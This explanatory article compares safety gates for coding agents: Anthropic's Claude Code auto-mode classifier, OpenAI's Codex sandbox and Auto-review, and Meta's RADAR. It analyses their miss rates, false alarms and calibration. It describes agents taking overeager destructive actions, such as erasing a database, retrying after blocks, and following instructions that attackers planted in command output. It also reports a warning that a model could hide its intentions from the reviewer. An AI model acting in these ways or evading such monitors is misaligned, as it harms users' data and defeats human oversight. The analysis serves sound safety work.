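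The second stage therefore lets about ten more dangerous actions through to avoid 81,000 false alarms. If a person spent two minutes on every false alarm, this would save about 16,000 minutes per extra miss. But in auto mode, a false alarm usually only makes the agent try again. If that takes ten seconds, the second stage saves about 1,300 minutes per extra miss. That is worthwhile if a miss deletes branches that take 200 minutes to rebuild, but not if it deletes a database that takes 20,000.

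An agent that tries again after a refusal gives the classifier more chances to miss a dangerous action. If the agent makes three dangerous attempts and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, there is a 43% chance that at least one runs before Claude Code turns to a person. In practice the errors are probably correlated, and the instruction to find a safer way should make later attempts less dangerous.

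### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Vague requests could mislead it, and so could an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the current rules, an approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history unless the user also names the branch.

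Users often don't specify which actions they permit. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the answer key counts only deleting the user's own files as permitted. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. None of the three products was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

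Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that didn't appear in the request or in any command's output. Switching to a stronger model didn't help, because no model can apply a rule it hasn't been given. Yang and colleagues then stated the permitted scope in each request, such as "only files that belong to this user", and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
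|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The first column differs from the original runs because the verdicts vary. The same 24 actions produced 10, 13 and 16 misses when Claude Code's classifier judged them three times.)

The statements came from the answer key, so they were more complete than anything a busy user would write. But the improvement still supports the earlier point that one sentence about what people need can supply information that general knowledge lacks. Giving that sentence to the agent may help even more than giving it to the classifier. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

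Hiding command output from the classifier can also make it miss forbidden actions, because a job's ID number alone doesn't reveal its owner. In a test that stated the scope, nine models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without that output and 4% with it. Anthropic withholds the output because attackers can plant instructions in it. Anthropic also found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received the output and the agent's own messages.

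### Planted commands and real sessions

Later tests gave different miss rates. In the August 2026 study with human testers, the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the different kind of task, not to an error in Anthropic's figures.

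In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manual ones. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

The two figures are hard to compare because both are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. For example, serious harm might occur in 63 of 10,000 manual sessions and 63 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, and 1,000 manual sessions in total, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because blocked commands look alarming in a log, the auto mode rate would be 2.4%, even though auto mode had not reduced serious harm. The bias could also run the other way and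 make auto mode's benefit look smaller than it is.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so people who follow this advice do their most dangerous work in manual sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, but either problem could cause that too.

The number of blocks is an even weaker measure of safety. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing at least one block. False alarms alone could therefore explain why about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, a figure Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful.

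### OpenAI's sandbox and its reviewer

Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit only certain folders and normally can't reach the network. It doesn't need approval to act within the sandbox, but it must request approval for anything outside it. In the mode OpenAI calls Auto-review, a second model answers these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reduction in interruptions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, so the reduction was 240-fold, in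 line with the overall figure of about 200. At eight seconds each, the 720 prompts would have taken 96 minutes, while a person asked only three questions has time to read each one properly.

A model that approved everything would also have a high approval rate, so the 99% figure has to be read alongside tests on dangerous actions. The reviewing model denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions that followed planted instructions to leak secrets or run an attacker's code, but this fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny.

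An outside test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs produced a less favourable result. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on both companies' agents. On Codex, 19.0% of attempts succeeded without review and 5.8% with it, so Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. On Claude Code, none succeeded in auto mode and only 0.09% succeeded without the classifier, so nearly all of the difference between the companies came from the agents themselves. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

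In terms of the cost rule, the sandbox reduces the loss L without estimating the probability p. An agent that can't reach the company's servers can't erase its backups, however badly it misjudges the risk, but it can still ruin the files it is allowed to edit. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewing model never checks actions, or make a harmful request appear innocent.

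Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewing model receives command output and the agent's visible messages, and it can look things up itself (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). It rates an action's risk separately from how clearly the user authorised it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one with enough authorisation.

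Separate ratings for authorisation and risk help only if the final decision uses both properly. In one of the runs where Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope, Codex's reviewing model gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In explaining 15 of the 16 approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. The model had rated the authorisation of these actions correctly, but approved them because their risk was only medium. A rule that blocks any action with either low authorisation or high risk would have stopped all 76.

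### Meta's ranking of code changes

Meta uses a numerical risk estimate for finished code changes, not for single commands. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides whether a change can go into the company's code without a human reviewer. A trained model predicts how likely the change is to cause trouble, mainly a failure in a live service, and ranks it against other changes. By default, changes written by people qualify only if they rank among the safest 5%. Changes from most AI tools must be in the safest 20%, and those from automated sources with a good record must be in the safest half.

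A change also has to pass fixed rules and a review by a language model, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and no warning signs. Automated sources based on stored prompts need 60 days without an incident, a low rate of reversals and a minimum number of accepted changes. By the rule of three, 300 changes without an incident would show only that the source's incident rate is probably below 1%.

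RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one-third the rate. Some difference is inevitable because RADAR picks the changes that look safest. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone has reviewed either. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that RADAR ranks changes well by risk than that human review can be dropped.

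Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't reduce safety. They report a 60% approval rate after the change but give no earlier rate, and they don't compare incidents in the two periods.

Similarly, according to Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase reversals or incidents. This sets the threshold from results, without estimating probabilities, but it takes a lot of data when incidents are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the incident rate from one to two per 10,000 changes, a team needs about 235,000 changes before the adjustment and as many after it. RADAR, which has reached 25,000 reviews a day, could collect each set in under two weeks, but a team that makes 100 changes a day would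 need more than six years for each.

### Can a yes-or-no verdict be calibrated?

Strictly speaking, auto mode's verdicts can't be calibrated, because they contain no probability to compare with outcomes. Its error rates measure how often the classifier is wrong on a given set of actions, not how likely a particular blocked action was to do harm. At the March error rates, a block is correct about 2% of the time if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and about 17% of the time if one in 1,000 is.

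The classifier's first stage outputs a single word, but the underlying language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce. Anthropic could compare the probability of "block" with what happened afterwards and recalibrate it. As described earlier, this would be difficult because blocked actions leave no outcome and serious harm is rare. OpenAI's ratings of low, medium and high risk could be checked in the same way, by counting how often actions with each rating do harm.

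Meta's percentiles only rank changes by risk, although they look more like probabilities. If AI tools began to write changes that were all twice as dangerous, the percentiles would stay the same, but the safest half would cause twice as many incidents. Yet Meta is in the best position to calibrate its score. Many of the changes that RADAR sends to a human reviewer also end up in the code, so Meta can see outcomes for high scores as well as low ones. Adams and colleagues could publish the share of changes at each percentile that caused an incident, so that an organisation would know how much risk it accepts by choosing the safest half.

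### What is left for people to decide

With these systems, people oversee the agent mostly before and after it acts. Beforehand, they write the rules and describe what to trust. A user can also tell Claude "don't push", and the classifier will then block pushes until the user lifts the ban. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if the message disappears, so does the ban. A written rule is more reliable, but it can still miss some commands. For example, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" doesn't cover the same command with an option between the two words.

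People can read the logs after an agent acts, which works for damage that somebody can still repair. At OpenAI, an AI system first sorts through security alerts about Codex, then passes its analysis to the security team.

In between, a person decides very little. In automated runs of Claude Code there may be nobody to ask, so after repeated blocks the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work. The permission prompts that auto mode removed were a weak safeguard, since human testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. The larger loss is that nobody checks for dangerous actions the classifier misses.

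Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users can follow this advice only if they know in advance that a session will affect production. The agent that erased PocketOS's database was working on a routine task in a test environment, where few people would have thought to switch auto mode off.
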